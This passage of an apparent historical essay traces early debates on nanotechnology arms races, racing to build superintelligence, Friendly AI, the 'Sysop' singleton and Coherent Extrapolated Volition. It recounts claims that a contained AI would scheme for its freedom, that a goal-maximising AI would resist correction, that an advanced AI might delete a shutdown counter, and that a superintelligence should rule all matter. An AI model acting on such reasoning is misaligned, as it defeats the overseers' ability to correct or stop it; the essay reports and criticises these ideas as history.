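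If both sides came through the build-up with equal forces, Gubrud expected their small weapons to fill the oceans and near-Earth space, mixed together at close range. The more weapons there are, the nearer each one is to an enemy and the less time a strike takes. An attacker can order all its weapons to fire at the same instant, whereas the victim's alarm can spread no faster than light. The advantage of firing first therefore grows as the build-up continues, even if neither side wants a war.

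Fear of nuclear retaliation had kept the superpowers from fighting, but Gubrud thought that deep shelters, cheap interceptors and insect-sized sabotage devices could weaken that fear. He was less sure of this part of his argument. The factories that made these could also produce warheads by the million, so he conceded that a new and worse balance of terror might replace the old one.

Gubrud argued that AGI could create the same danger without assemblers. During the Cold War, he pointed out, people limited the pace of arms production because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted futile arms races. A production system that runs without people can in principle build more of itself, though more slowly than assemblers could, and its owners can order it into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud's worst case was for assemblers to arrive together with AGI, or after somebody had worked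 out AGI's design. If assemblers came earlier, the world would at least have time to get used to them.

He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead a race for assemblers, with Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in. But in 1997, he wrote, "there isn't any race and no one is even close". He thought one would probably start when assemblers seemed about five years of work away. He also doubted that anyone could win it decisively, because even a few years' lead would cost a great deal and the others would be rushing to catch up. He thought countries would race anyway, because each would fear another getting such a lead.

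Gubrud therefore argued against trying to win. He wanted nuclear disarmament, a treaty against weapons in orbit, and inspections thorough enough to show that nobody was preparing a mass build-up. Ultimately he saw no way to avoid war except "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime", under which nations would keep their own local laws. He acknowledged that this would be hard to achieve, writing that arms control has no natural supporters except a public afraid of war, and that the public is least afraid in the calm years when agreement would be easiest.

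### A "quick kill" before nanotechnology

The paper had reached the Extropians list by January 1999, when a member invited others to guess how the next major technologies would turn out. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. He thought the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected that naive researchers would release the information and someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines that had consumed everything else.

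He wrote that humanity's main hope was to build a seed AI first. He proposed an open-source project that he would oversee himself, on the scale of Linux, the free operating system that volunteers around the world help write. In the meantime, he thought nanotechnology researchers should work in threes and take the best truth tests available, ideally with their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. He expected the outcome, good or bad, to be settled by about 2025.

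Billy Brown, another member, answered that the people at Foresight took grey goo seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it. That evening Yudkowsky shifted his case from accidents to war. He called Gubrud's paper "the only halfway sane analysis I've seen". He wrote that nanotechnology was far more destructive than nuclear weapons, gave less visible warning, suited a first strike better and offered larger rewards for use. He argued that deterrence would fail and that threatened nuclear powers might strike first, and concluded, "So the world will blow up." He cited the paper to defend the quick kill, which he had proposed more than two hours earlier, and it is unclear from the thread whether he got the idea from Gubrud.

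Yudkowsky accepted Gubrud's account of the danger but proposed a different remedy. Gubrud wanted governments to agree not to race each other. Yudkowsky treated the war as close to certain and wanted programmers to race to finish a different technology before it began.

He also reversed the order that Gubrud considered safer. A quick kill works only if the AI reaches superintelligence, and turns out well, before anyone has assemblers. An AI that became an excellent engineer but advanced no further would bring about something close to Gubrud's worst case, because people could start designing weapons for assemblers to build as soon as the first assembler worked.

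Brown described much the same danger the next morning. If people automated engineering well before they built an assembler, he wrote, whoever first used nanotechnology for war would instantly become the world's dominant military power, and a lead of a few weeks would be enough. He thought the attitudes common among scientists "unfortunately" made it unlikely that the leader would act so decisively, and that the likely result was a very short arms race followed by a war with few survivors. If automated engineering and nanotechnology arrived together, politics would have time to adjust, and he saw a good chance of peace because the nations most likely to develop them first wanted neither suicide nor conquest.

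Of these January messages, Brown's first scenario comes closest to claiming that the first country to get the technology will rule the others. The scenario depends on the leading country knowing that it is ahead, but its rivals would have good reason to hide their progress. Brown's reassurance about peaceful nations also misses Gubrud's point that two countries with no wish for conquest could still each be afraid to let the other move first.

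By 19 January the discussion had the subject line "Nanotech Arms Race", but the combatants in it were now "I" and "you" instead of countries. Brown and Yudkowsky were working out whether huge nuclear weapons could stop comets that an enemy threw at a planet. Brown concluded that a determined attacker would eventually land a bomb, so people would have to move into space or live very deep underground. A week later Yudkowsky explained that tiny robots could link arms to form a robot of any size and dissolve into dust when someone came looking. Brown quoted his broader claim that nanotechnology favours attack over defence even more than nuclear weapons do.

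Dan Clemmensen asked why they were discussing attack and defence, since he thought nanotechnology without superintelligence was essentially impossible. Brown replied that people could build an assembler and make simple things with it, such as a diamond-like shovel, but every complicated product would need its own design. A robot that builds nuclear weapons would take a multibillion-dollar research project. Brown expected design costs to then fall to nothing, over a period that might last decades or minutes. Until they did, military nanotechnology would come "with a price tag", and the competition would look more like an ordinary arms race.

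The cost of developing a new weapon determines who can compete. Gubrud assumed the contest would be mainly between governments, which follows if each weapon costs billions. But if designs cost nothing, any researcher with an assembler is a threat, which makes it easier to understand Yudkowsky's fear that one of them would try to take over the world.

### Ten times better

Den Otter still thought that AI was the greater danger. Replying to his March message, Yudkowsky had argued that if den Otter was right, humanity was in "a snake-pit" of mutual sabotage, and no individual could have more than a one in a hundred chance of winning. In that case, he wrote, den Otter would do better to help create an AI Power "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

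The argument resumed in July, when den Otter called the AI approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He proposed that everybody on an uploading project upload at the same moment. Paul Hughes agreed. In *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, Hughes (1999) wrote that he had always promoted IA, the enhancement of human intelligence, over AI.

Yudkowsky replied that, at the current rate of progress, he expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond human level in 2020, uploading in 2040, and uploading for the average person in 2060. On that timeline, to upload everyone together, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnology war for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40 years, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20 years.

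Den Otter answered that he didn't need to wait for the average person. He only had to be in the first wave, so he would have to hold off war for 25 years and AI for 20. He added that anyone serious about joining that wave should get rich. He also noticed that Yudkowsky's dates put nanotechnology five years ahead of AI, which would give nanotechnology ample time to wipe out civilisation if it was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. He argued that people could flee or even fight nanotechnology, but not a superhuman AI.

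Yudkowsky responded on 25 July with a short calculation, which survives because Hughes quoted it in his reply. It takes den Otter's own survival as the goal:

- The chance that a given person will be among the first six to upload is one in a billion, or six places for six billion people.
- An extremely optimistic figure for den Otter's chance is 1%.
- An extremely pessimistic figure for the chance that AIs are benevolent is 10%.
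- Since 10% ÷ 1% = 10, it is "10 times better to concentrate on AI".

The comparison is between the best case for uploading and the worst case for AI, so if the figures are right, milder assumptions only strengthen the result. Hughes accepted both figures for uploading. He asked what probability of benevolence Yudkowsky considered likely, and why, and said he remained unconvinced until he heard an answer. He was right to press on this point, because the conclusion depends on the 10% figure and the quoted lines give no reason for it. At 1% the two options are equal, and at 0.1% uploading is ten times better.

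The calculation also omits the chance that each project finishes first. If *A* is that chance for AI and *U* is that chance for uploading, the comparison is between *A* × 10% and *U* × 1%, and the ratio is ten only if *A* and *U* are equal. This omission doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because he dated uploading twenty years later than AI, which made *U* tiny.

A more damaging omission is how much one person's work changes the odds. A benevolent AI would save den Otter whether or not he had helped to build it. If his help raised the chance that AI comes first by a tenth of a percentage point, he would gain 0.1% × 10%, or one chance in ten thousand. A place among the first uploads, however, goes only to somebody who works for it. If uploading has even a 5% chance of coming first, that work gains him about 5% × 1%, or five chances in ten thousand. A purely selfish man could sensibly work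 on his own upload and hope that other people build a benevolent AI. This objection follows a rule that Yudkowsky (1999) himself stated in *The Plan to Singularity*: what matters is how much an action changes a probability, not the probability's absolute size.

The calculation also treats everyone outside the first wave as lost. Three days later Yudkowsky pointed out that if the first uploads were charitable, the second wave would be much safer than the first, whose members would be more like suicide volunteers. More saw no reason for superintelligences to treat new uploads as competitors, since the newcomers would be additional people to deal with productively. Den Otter replied that at a certain level of power the drawbacks of competition outweigh its benefits, so a superintelligence would try to bring everything under its control. More thought that even very powerful beings would gain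 from cooperation, and that omnipotence was a fantasy for religions. If More was right, coming second would not be fatal, and there was much less reason to race.

Finally, the pessimistic figure implies a 90% chance that the AI is not benevolent. That makes little difference to den Otter's own odds of survival if he expects to die anyway unless he is in the first wave. But everyone else would share the risk without having chosen it, and his odds of survival cannot justify that.

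### Governments, companies and volunteers

The July debate had so far been about what private individuals should do. On 3 August, Davis (1999) predicted in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)* that governments would not leave the work to them. He wrote that both AI and enhanced human intelligence had military potential, so the danger of an adversary "beating" the United States to either "must compel the US to 'stay ahead'". He expected the National Security Agency, the CIA and the armed forces to run programmes that were heading for AI or likely to turn into it. He also predicted that a serious domestic project would begin once anyone else looked able to reach the goal.

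Jeff Davis called this a shame and would have preferred a civilian or academic setting. He expected the government to be careful, with layers of containment, off switches, and restrictions on the machine's abilities until its controllers had verified that they could control it. But he thought the AI would eventually realise that it was in a cage and would have to scheme for its freedom, and that even at its best a government "would be a poor master for a superior intelligence". He asked the list for a solution.

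J. R. Molloy agreed with the prediction. He claimed, without offering evidence, that American work on AI was already classified and that anyone on the list who got too close would soon go missing.

Yudkowsky refused to take sides between countries. He wrote that he would be happy to help the United States with a programme to enhance human intelligence, and equally happy to help "China, Iraq, or Serbia" if they asked first. NATO had stopped bombing Serbia less than two months earlier. He explained that it was hard to be patriotic after renouncing his allegiance to humanity. He would also jump at the chance to work on a government AI, but not if the military wanted to load it with "coercions", because he believed that nobody could build a controllable AI that improved itself. He said a free AI would always be far ahead of a supposedly controlled one, and generals who couldn't understand this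 would "have to lose their battles without me". His alternative was an open-source project whose programmers stayed anonymous by encrypting their messages.

Hughes suggested that volunteers could have more computing power than any government if somebody found an efficient way to pool computers on the internet. He conceded that governments could use the same method, and that several parties would then compete to create superintelligences.

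Davis replied on 7 August with a technical argument for control. He argued that a program can't outgrow its hardware, so researchers could start with a small machine, measure how much the AI improves itself, and add capacity only if it behaves well. He doubted that the authorities would let amateurs build a superintelligence any more than a nuclear weapon or a lethal virus. But he encouraged Yudkowsky to try, since a "good" AI might be the only feasible defence against a "bad" one.

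Yudkowsky answered that the first self-improving AI would use its hardware so wastefully that, once it had rewritten its own code, the same machine could run a mind beyond human level. If so, even a small experiment to measure the jump could be dangerous. He also thought that an AI with badly designed motives could be an awful weapon but couldn't reach superintelligence, so he saw little need for a good AI to fight a bad one. This guess about how minds work removed a main reason to care whether an American, Serbian or anonymous team finished first.

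John Clark joined in on 13 August with two reasons why the military would not build AI first. He argued that deep secrecy raises a project's costs and slows its progress, by about 30%, he estimated. He also argued that AI would be worth as much to civilians as to soldiers, so the chance to make a fortune would draw the brightest people into companies. He gave no source for the 30%, and the wartime atomic bomb project had moved quickly and recruited brilliant people despite tight secrecy. His second reason is stronger, because no companies were competing with the bomb project for its physicists.

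Clark then asked Davis to imagine a researcher who has spent a whole career on AI, is making good progress, and knows that the first team to succeed will have a huge advantage. Other teams are also working on it and may or may not be ahead. Clark asked whether that researcher would deliberately slow down. He was describing a race between projects, but his question applies equally to Davis's government programme, because a government that starts work out of fear of an adversary has the same reason to cut short the careful testing Davis expected from it.

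### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky's plan set a schedule for the race against nanotechnology. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He now gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, while AI at its existing pace would take until 2020. AI would therefore lose by ten years, as den Otter had more or less pointed out. Yudkowsky proposed speeding AI up, with a target of 2010 and preferably 2005. He argued that money could accelerate AI relatively easily, but that uploading was too far behind for money to help.

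The work would start with founding the Singularity Institute, which would pay for a prototype. Volunteers would improve the open-source code, and companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and repair. Their improvements would feed back into the project. Eventually a smaller team would use the results to build the seed AI and run it on a rented supercomputer. He estimated that he needed around $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. With $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "may even be able to beat the nanowar deadline".

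Such an industry would have spread AI tools widely before the seed AI was ready. Yudkowsky's model for the early stages was Eurisko, a program by the researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in tasks from playing games to designing computer chips. Better versions of it in thousands of companies would have moved the world toward automated engineering, which Brown thought most dangerous if it came well before the first assembler. If the seed AI was then not ready in time, the plan would have increased the risk of the war it was meant to prevent.

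The deadline also affected who would make the decisions. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that the AI would be ready to run and the institute's board would lose its nerve or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted whoever knew most about the AI to decide how to program it. He opposed giving that power to a board, a government or a vote of all humanity because he considered it an engineering question. Davis had hoped that a government project would hesitate once the AI was ready to run. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had marked much of the plan as obsolete, because the institute now existed and expected a private team to design the seed AI.

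### National rivalry as a reason not to hold back

If nanotechnology was the danger and AI was behind, delaying nanotechnology would have helped as much as speeding up AI. Yudkowsky (2000) raised this possibility in *The Singularitarian Principles* and rejected it under the heading "Nonsuppression". In his view, Singularitarians should not try to stop other people from developing a technology, though they could oppose anyone who deliberately moved against them. He did favour stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed.

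His reasons were partly about his allies. Some transhumanists loved nanotechnology and expected AI to exterminate humanity. He compared the two camps to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it. If each camp sabotaged the other's work, he thought, less thoughtful organisations would build both technologies. He also expected a law against nanotechnology to lead to a law against AI, and he admitted that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

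The remaining reason, he wrote, was that if the Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, just as a refusal to build nuclear weapons could have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. The atomic bomb is an awkward example because fear of a German bomb helped to start the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. This fits Gubrud's warning that countries may race because they fear a lead that no rival has. The argument also depends on the assumption that a temporary ban would be useless. In a race between technologies, delaying nanotechnology by a few years could be enough if AI researchers use the time.

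In the Plan, Yudkowsky also used national competition as an argument to sway politicians, though he didn't mind which country hosted the winner. If American regulation became too inconvenient, he would move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He saw a slight chance that legislators who understood this would drop a ban, since it would only hurt American industry.

He also would not endorse a race between projects. In the Principles he called it a mistake to think that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe, because he expected forces that large to treat all humans alike. People who believed this could still be Singularitarians if they were willing to let a fellow member get there first, a condition that Den Otter, who wanted to be first himself, would not have met.

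These discussions are mostly about the race between technologies, mainly because Yudkowsky wrote so much of them. His opponents mostly accepted that framing and disagreed about which technology should win. In the August thread about governments, Davis and Molloy expected the state to lead, Clark backed companies, and Hughes and Yudkowsky looked to volunteers. A handful of messages can't show what the whole list believed, and threads about war and secret agencies probably make its members seem to have thought about countries more often than they did.

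Support for a national race was even rarer. Few people on the libertarian list wanted any government to own a superintelligence, and Davis, who stated the national argument most clearly, regretted its conclusion. Brown came closer to endorsing a national race when he said it was unfortunate that a leading power would probably hesitate, but he did not say which country he hoped would lead.

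## Friendly AI and the SL4 list, 2000–2006

In May 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel discussed starting an organisation at a Foresight Institute gathering, and in July they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Under Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, its one urgent job was to finish a superintelligence before nanotechnology led to war. For years the institute did little except support his research, so its view of the danger changed when his did. By 2004 he expected careless AI researchers to destroy the human race unless a careful project finished first.

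SL4, the mailing list Yudkowsky had opened that February, took its name from his scale of "shock levels". Each level covers a more extreme set of future technologies, and a person's level is the highest one they can think about calmly. In *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute told readers that they had probably picked the right level if lower ones seemed boring and higher ones looked "flaky". In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everybody used the scale to describe what fascinated them rather than what they could consider calmly. He explained that someone at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy without being shocked, and he placed New Agers at about minus three because pyramids still impressed them.

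The scale measures how calmly people react to an idea, not how well they judge it. Someone who had thought hard about superintelligence and found it implausible had no obvious place on it. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that advanced topics were usually preferred on SL4 to repeating the basics. This probably made the list a better place to argue about what a superintelligence should do than about whether anyone could build one.

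### From haste to caution

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality, which led him to think he only had to build a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, an age he reached in September 1999.

He gave two reasons for the change. The programmers might not get the AI's goals right on the first try, and an AI that maximises a fixed goal will not let anyone alter it. Suppose programmers tell an AI to produce as many smiles as possible. It can predict that a corrected version of itself would produce fewer, so it has a reason to prevent the correction, and an early mistake becomes permanent.

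His older posts partly support this account. By September 1998, a year before he turned twenty, he had stopped promising that superintelligences would spare people, but he was then willing to defer to them even if they didn't. Around 2000 he added the idea that an AI that killed everyone would be an engineering failure, which a better design could have prevented.

Yudkowsky (2001) at first expected safety to require only modest extra work. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he predicted that even a project in a great hurry would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for safety as for the rest of the AI. He also cited a list by Bostrom that ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden human extinction. Three years later, he called designing a stable goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity "the hard part". Wiping out humanity was easier,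 he wrote, because people could do it by tacking together a few things that worked without understanding why.

### A goal system for unlimited power

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He required that its safety not depend on limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Members of the Extropians list had used God as a measure of how capable a machine might become, and Yudkowsky now required the design to remain safe at that level of capability.

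Rules like Asimov's laws fail if the AI wants something else and becomes clever enough to get round them. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote. He therefore wanted Friendliness to be the AI's own ultimate goal, and everything else, including self-improvement, to be a means to it.

But an AI with a fixed definition of Friendliness would defend the definition's mistakes. He proposed that the AI treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what Friendliness is, much as a scientist treats readings from an instrument that may be faulty. A correction would then help the AI discover what it is trying to do, so it would have no reason to resist.

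Yudkowsky illustrated how such an AI could overrule its makers with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would use whichever side really was safer, even if its programmers favored the other. This example is easy because the parties share an aim. For harder disputes, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to draw on the mental processes that all humans use to form moral views. This helps only to the extent that those processes lead different people to similar conclusions.

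He also proposed a simpler safeguard, which he thought every self-improving program should have. A program that normally made about 1,000 improvements to itself a day would count them. If it reached 50,000 without a human check, it would stop improving and call the programmers, and at 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. It would check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine might improve a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky admitted that the limit could miss a few excellent improvements. A more advanced AI might also remove the counter as a bug, so beyond a certain point it would have to understand and accept the reason for stopping.

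Because a rival could catch up during a pause, Yudkowsky wanted any pause to be short enough not to give a significant advantage to a project that ignored Friendliness. A project with a smaller lead would therefore have less time to pause. He also hoped that a project in the middle of a sudden takeoff would call the institute's specialist, and that the specialist would tell nobody else, "including me", in case publicity caused a panic.

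### The Sysop

Yudkowsky expected a successful Friendly AI to have almost unlimited potential power, and saw no good reason why it "should not race at maximum speed to superintelligence". He argued that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI would not have that tendency unless somebody built it in. This answers the worry about corruption, but an AI with slightly wrong goals can do harm without being corrupt, and more power would make the harm worse.

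He thought the AI would probably use its power to become a "Sysop", a name taken from the system operators who run computer networks. It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and enforce a few basic rules. He argued for this by considering the alternative in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where people who have uploaded their minds live in many independent communities. He imagined giving each community its own superintelligence:

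- If attack is stronger than defence, one of them will eventually turn out to be an aggressor and swallow the others, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades.
- If defence is stronger, some ruler will eventually create and torture countless minds behind walls that nobody can break.

An authority underneath all the communities could prevent both. But if its goals are wrong, no independent community is left to resist it, so the Sysop replaces many separate risks of disaster with a single one that affects everyone.

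The Sysop would be almost invisible in daily life. People could do what they liked with their own matter, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Everyone alive could upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, or stay on Earth. This was a singleton like Cade's, except that Yudkowsky saw it as protection against contests for power rather than the result of one.

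The programmers would be building an AI capable of ruling everyone, but he insisted that the AI, not the programmers, would decide whether it became a Sysop. It would do so only if it predicted good results, and would reject the idea if, for instance, the frustration of people who hated Sysops outweighed the suffering a Sysop prevented.

### Joy's proposal to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had meanwhile asked whether anyone should build intelligent machines at all. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him they were close. Joy calculated that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers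 of 2000, which would be enough to make such robots possible.

Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He thought small groups might be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He considered whether people could escape the danger by leaving Earth, but expected them to take their problems with them. He also rejected Drexler's plan for nanomachines that would protect living things like an immune system, because immune systems sometimes attack the body.

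The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, since it is very hard to end once it starts. But he saw no enemy like the one the atomic scientists had faced. He thought people were driven by their own habits, their economic system and a "competitive need to know", and could still decide to stop.

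His main precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by treaties on biological and chemical weapons in 1972 and 1993. He acknowledged that enforcement would be harder for technologies developed mainly by companies. Inspectors would have to enter private businesses on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

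Yudkowsky replied in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, which marked relinquishment with a minus sign. He objected to Joy's constant use of "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. At most, he argued, many countries would ban AI while computers kept improving. The technology would then come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He challenged anyone who disagreed to start by getting the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

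Yudkowsky argued against delay on the grounds that faster computers make it easier to build an AI by crude methods such as simulated evolution, but not to work out what goals the AI should have. Each year of waiting would therefore let less capable people build a dangerous AI without making a safe one any easier to build. This is a serious problem for a ban that does not restrict computer hardware. It matters much less if safety researchers use the extra years well, but Yudkowsky expected a ban to stop them from sharing their theory and to push AI projects out of public view. He did not discuss Joy's proposals for inspection.

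Yudkowsky also rated regulation negatively. He doubted that anybody could write a law that a court could verify and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, which would force bad programmers to write code that only looked well organised. He also expected legislators to demand unbreakable Asimov-style laws. He conceded that a review board could help if one of the leading projects was even less competent than the board, but he preferred to rely on the smartest researchers having the most advanced projects.

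By 2004 he no longer had much faith in that safeguard. He now worried about gifted, well-meaning young academics with plenty of venture capital. They seemed far more likely than terrorists to build the first AI, and the result would be just as deadly. If brilliant people could make that mistake, the case for leaving safety to the leading projects was much weaker than he had thought in 2001.

Only "selective support" received a plus sign, which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding up its development. This required no political majority, because each donor or programmer could help a little right away. Yudkowsky chose Friendly AI, arguing that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. The institute was already running its own Friendly AI project and trying to persuade others to adopt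 its theory.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The 2001 design left open what a Friendly AI should ultimately want. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew the facts.

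Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to make this kind of prediction for the whole of humanity. It would model people's minds and work out what they would want under several changes:

- *If they knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is.
- *If they thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with a complicated system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds an easier way.
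- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become a person who hates nobody. The AI does not count the killing as something Fred really wants.
- *If they had "grown up farther together".* The AI predicts how people would influence one another, and does not imagine each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then look for wishes that agree, weighing their strength as well as the number of people who hold them. A firm, settled preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to be more cautious the further a prediction departed from what people would recognise as their own view. Two days after writing these rules, he decided some might be too rigid to build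 in at the start, and he left both versions in the essay.

The procedure was meant only as a starting point. It could be replaced with another procedure, a legislature or no AI at all if that was what humanity was predicted to want. In June 2004 Yudkowsky explained on SL4 that decisions about the AI's code would also be based on humanity's will, so the AI would not be an independent being trying to satisfy that will from outside.

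All this was meant to keep the programmers from ruling the world. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more of a vote than anyone else. He tested the idea by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared making a mistake. They would ignore advice to become liberals, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to consider what it and everyone else would want if they knew more. He concluded that he should follow that advice himself.

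The programmers could switch the AI off before it took irreversible action, but could not steer it towards results they liked. If the first method gave a terrible answer, they might try a second and a third. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, which Yudkowsky thought was about as much as they should have. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to review the predicted result and approve or reject it.

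Yudkowsky admitted that the method could still produce something awful. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after all the improvements, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. Christian Rovner, a reader on the SL4 wiki, wanted certain rights that no majority could override. Yudkowsky replied that writing in a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. That left the Last Judge, whom the programmers would appoint, as the protection against a cruel majority. The programmers would also choose the first definition of "volition", and he acknowledged that different definitions might lead to different futures.

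He was careful about comparing the result to a god. He saw it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god", and he denied that the AI would have moral authority over anyone. Yet when people asked where it would get such power, he answered that it could tear a god apart "like tinfoil". He still considered "Applied Theology", his old joke title, an option if the plan failed, because he thought even rule by a humane god would be better than death.

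### Why finishing first became a safety measure

In 2000 Yudkowsky called it a mistake to think that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe. The 2004 essay still held that the winners would get no personal reward, but it argued that their work would decide everyone else's future. It said a careful project had to raise the money, solve the technical problems and start its AI "before anyone else throws something together". If a careless project got there first, the essay warned, its AI might cover the Solar System with tiny smiling faces, and there would be no chance to try again.

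This is a race between projects in which the winners' reward is that everybody survives. This view also gave Yudkowsky little reason to care which country won. He wrote that an AI built by al-Qaeda might fill the Solar System with tiny copies of the Qur'an, but that people would be just as dead if one built by well-meaning Americans filled it with smiling faces.

The argument also favoured the institute. Yudkowsky said he knew of at most one project that was cautious enough about its own moral judgement, and he clearly meant his own. Anyone who accepted this had a reason to help the institute finish first, but could hardly check whether it was as careful as it believed. An equally confident rival could use the same argument to justify hurrying.

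### Hibbard's case for politics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had been writing about superintelligent machines since 2001 and published a critique of the institute's guidelines in May 2003. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his dated list of writings, he called in November 2005 for humanity to learn about the technology and exercise "collective, democratic control" over it. Unlike Joy, he wanted governments to regulate AI, not ban it.

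*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) was a reply to Yudkowsky's essay and to messages on SL4. It objected that Yudkowsky told people to ignore politics and left them with nothing to do except support the institute. Yudkowsky had called political argument a distraction that feels like progress because human minds evolved in small tribes. He also required anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what kind of world the AI would create to donate to the institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for the period until the Singularity. Pointing out problems and discussing the technical side remained free.

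Hibbard found it hard to imagine that the institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government. He also objected that its main safety feature, under which the AI was supposed to shut down if it found that humanity's wishes did not agree, would not stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky had written that the programmers could always say no and leave humanity "no worse off than before". But by his own account of the race, the rivals would be closer to finishing by then. Shutting down would be safe only if something restrained the other projects, and Yudkowsky had rejected both regulation and relinquishment.

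Hibbard's own design was easier to criticise. He wanted an AI to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine them into a single measure, and learn to produce lasting happiness. Yudkowsky aimed his warning about tiny smiling faces at proposals of this kind. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would surely tell people from dolls and drawings. But an AI can know the difference and still prefer the drawings, if its training rewarded something that drawings provide more easily. Hibbard's better point was that Yudkowsky's AI would also have to recognise what humans want, and that Yudkowsky had not explained how.

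The two men also disagreed about whose wishes should count. Hibbard trusted actual voters, while Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea as long as people's decisions differed so much from what they would want on reflection. Voters can see the result of an election and change their minds at the next one, but under Yudkowsky's approach people would have to trust the AI's prediction of what they would want. Hibbard's confidence in voters also had limits. He predicted that the institute would lose any political fight to stop others from building AI because the public would want the benefits. The same voters might resist strict regulation.

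Hibbard did not expect the government to leave the matter to a small nonprofit. If the institute came first, he wrote, the United States would take over its project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose work the government had tried to keep secret after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard added that officials had since largely stopped trying to suppress such research, so the precedent shows that they might try a takeover but not that it would last. But Yudkowsky was publicly saying that the first superintelligence would settle the future of the world, and a government that believed him would have a strong reason to seize the project or start its own.

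## AGI builders and talk of national rivalry, 2001–2011

Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to hold back until somebody knew how to make a superintelligence safe. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran a small AI company, wanted to build a machine with general intelligence, but hardly anyone would pay for the work or even admit to an interest in it. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, remembered that around 2007 people in the field considered anyone who talked about general AI "at best eccentric", according to *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), a short history of the term.

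### A name and a conference

Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it was too provocative, because a program that does only one task is also real AI. As Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he e-mailed some friends for ideas, and Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel found it a little dull, but nobody suggested anything better.

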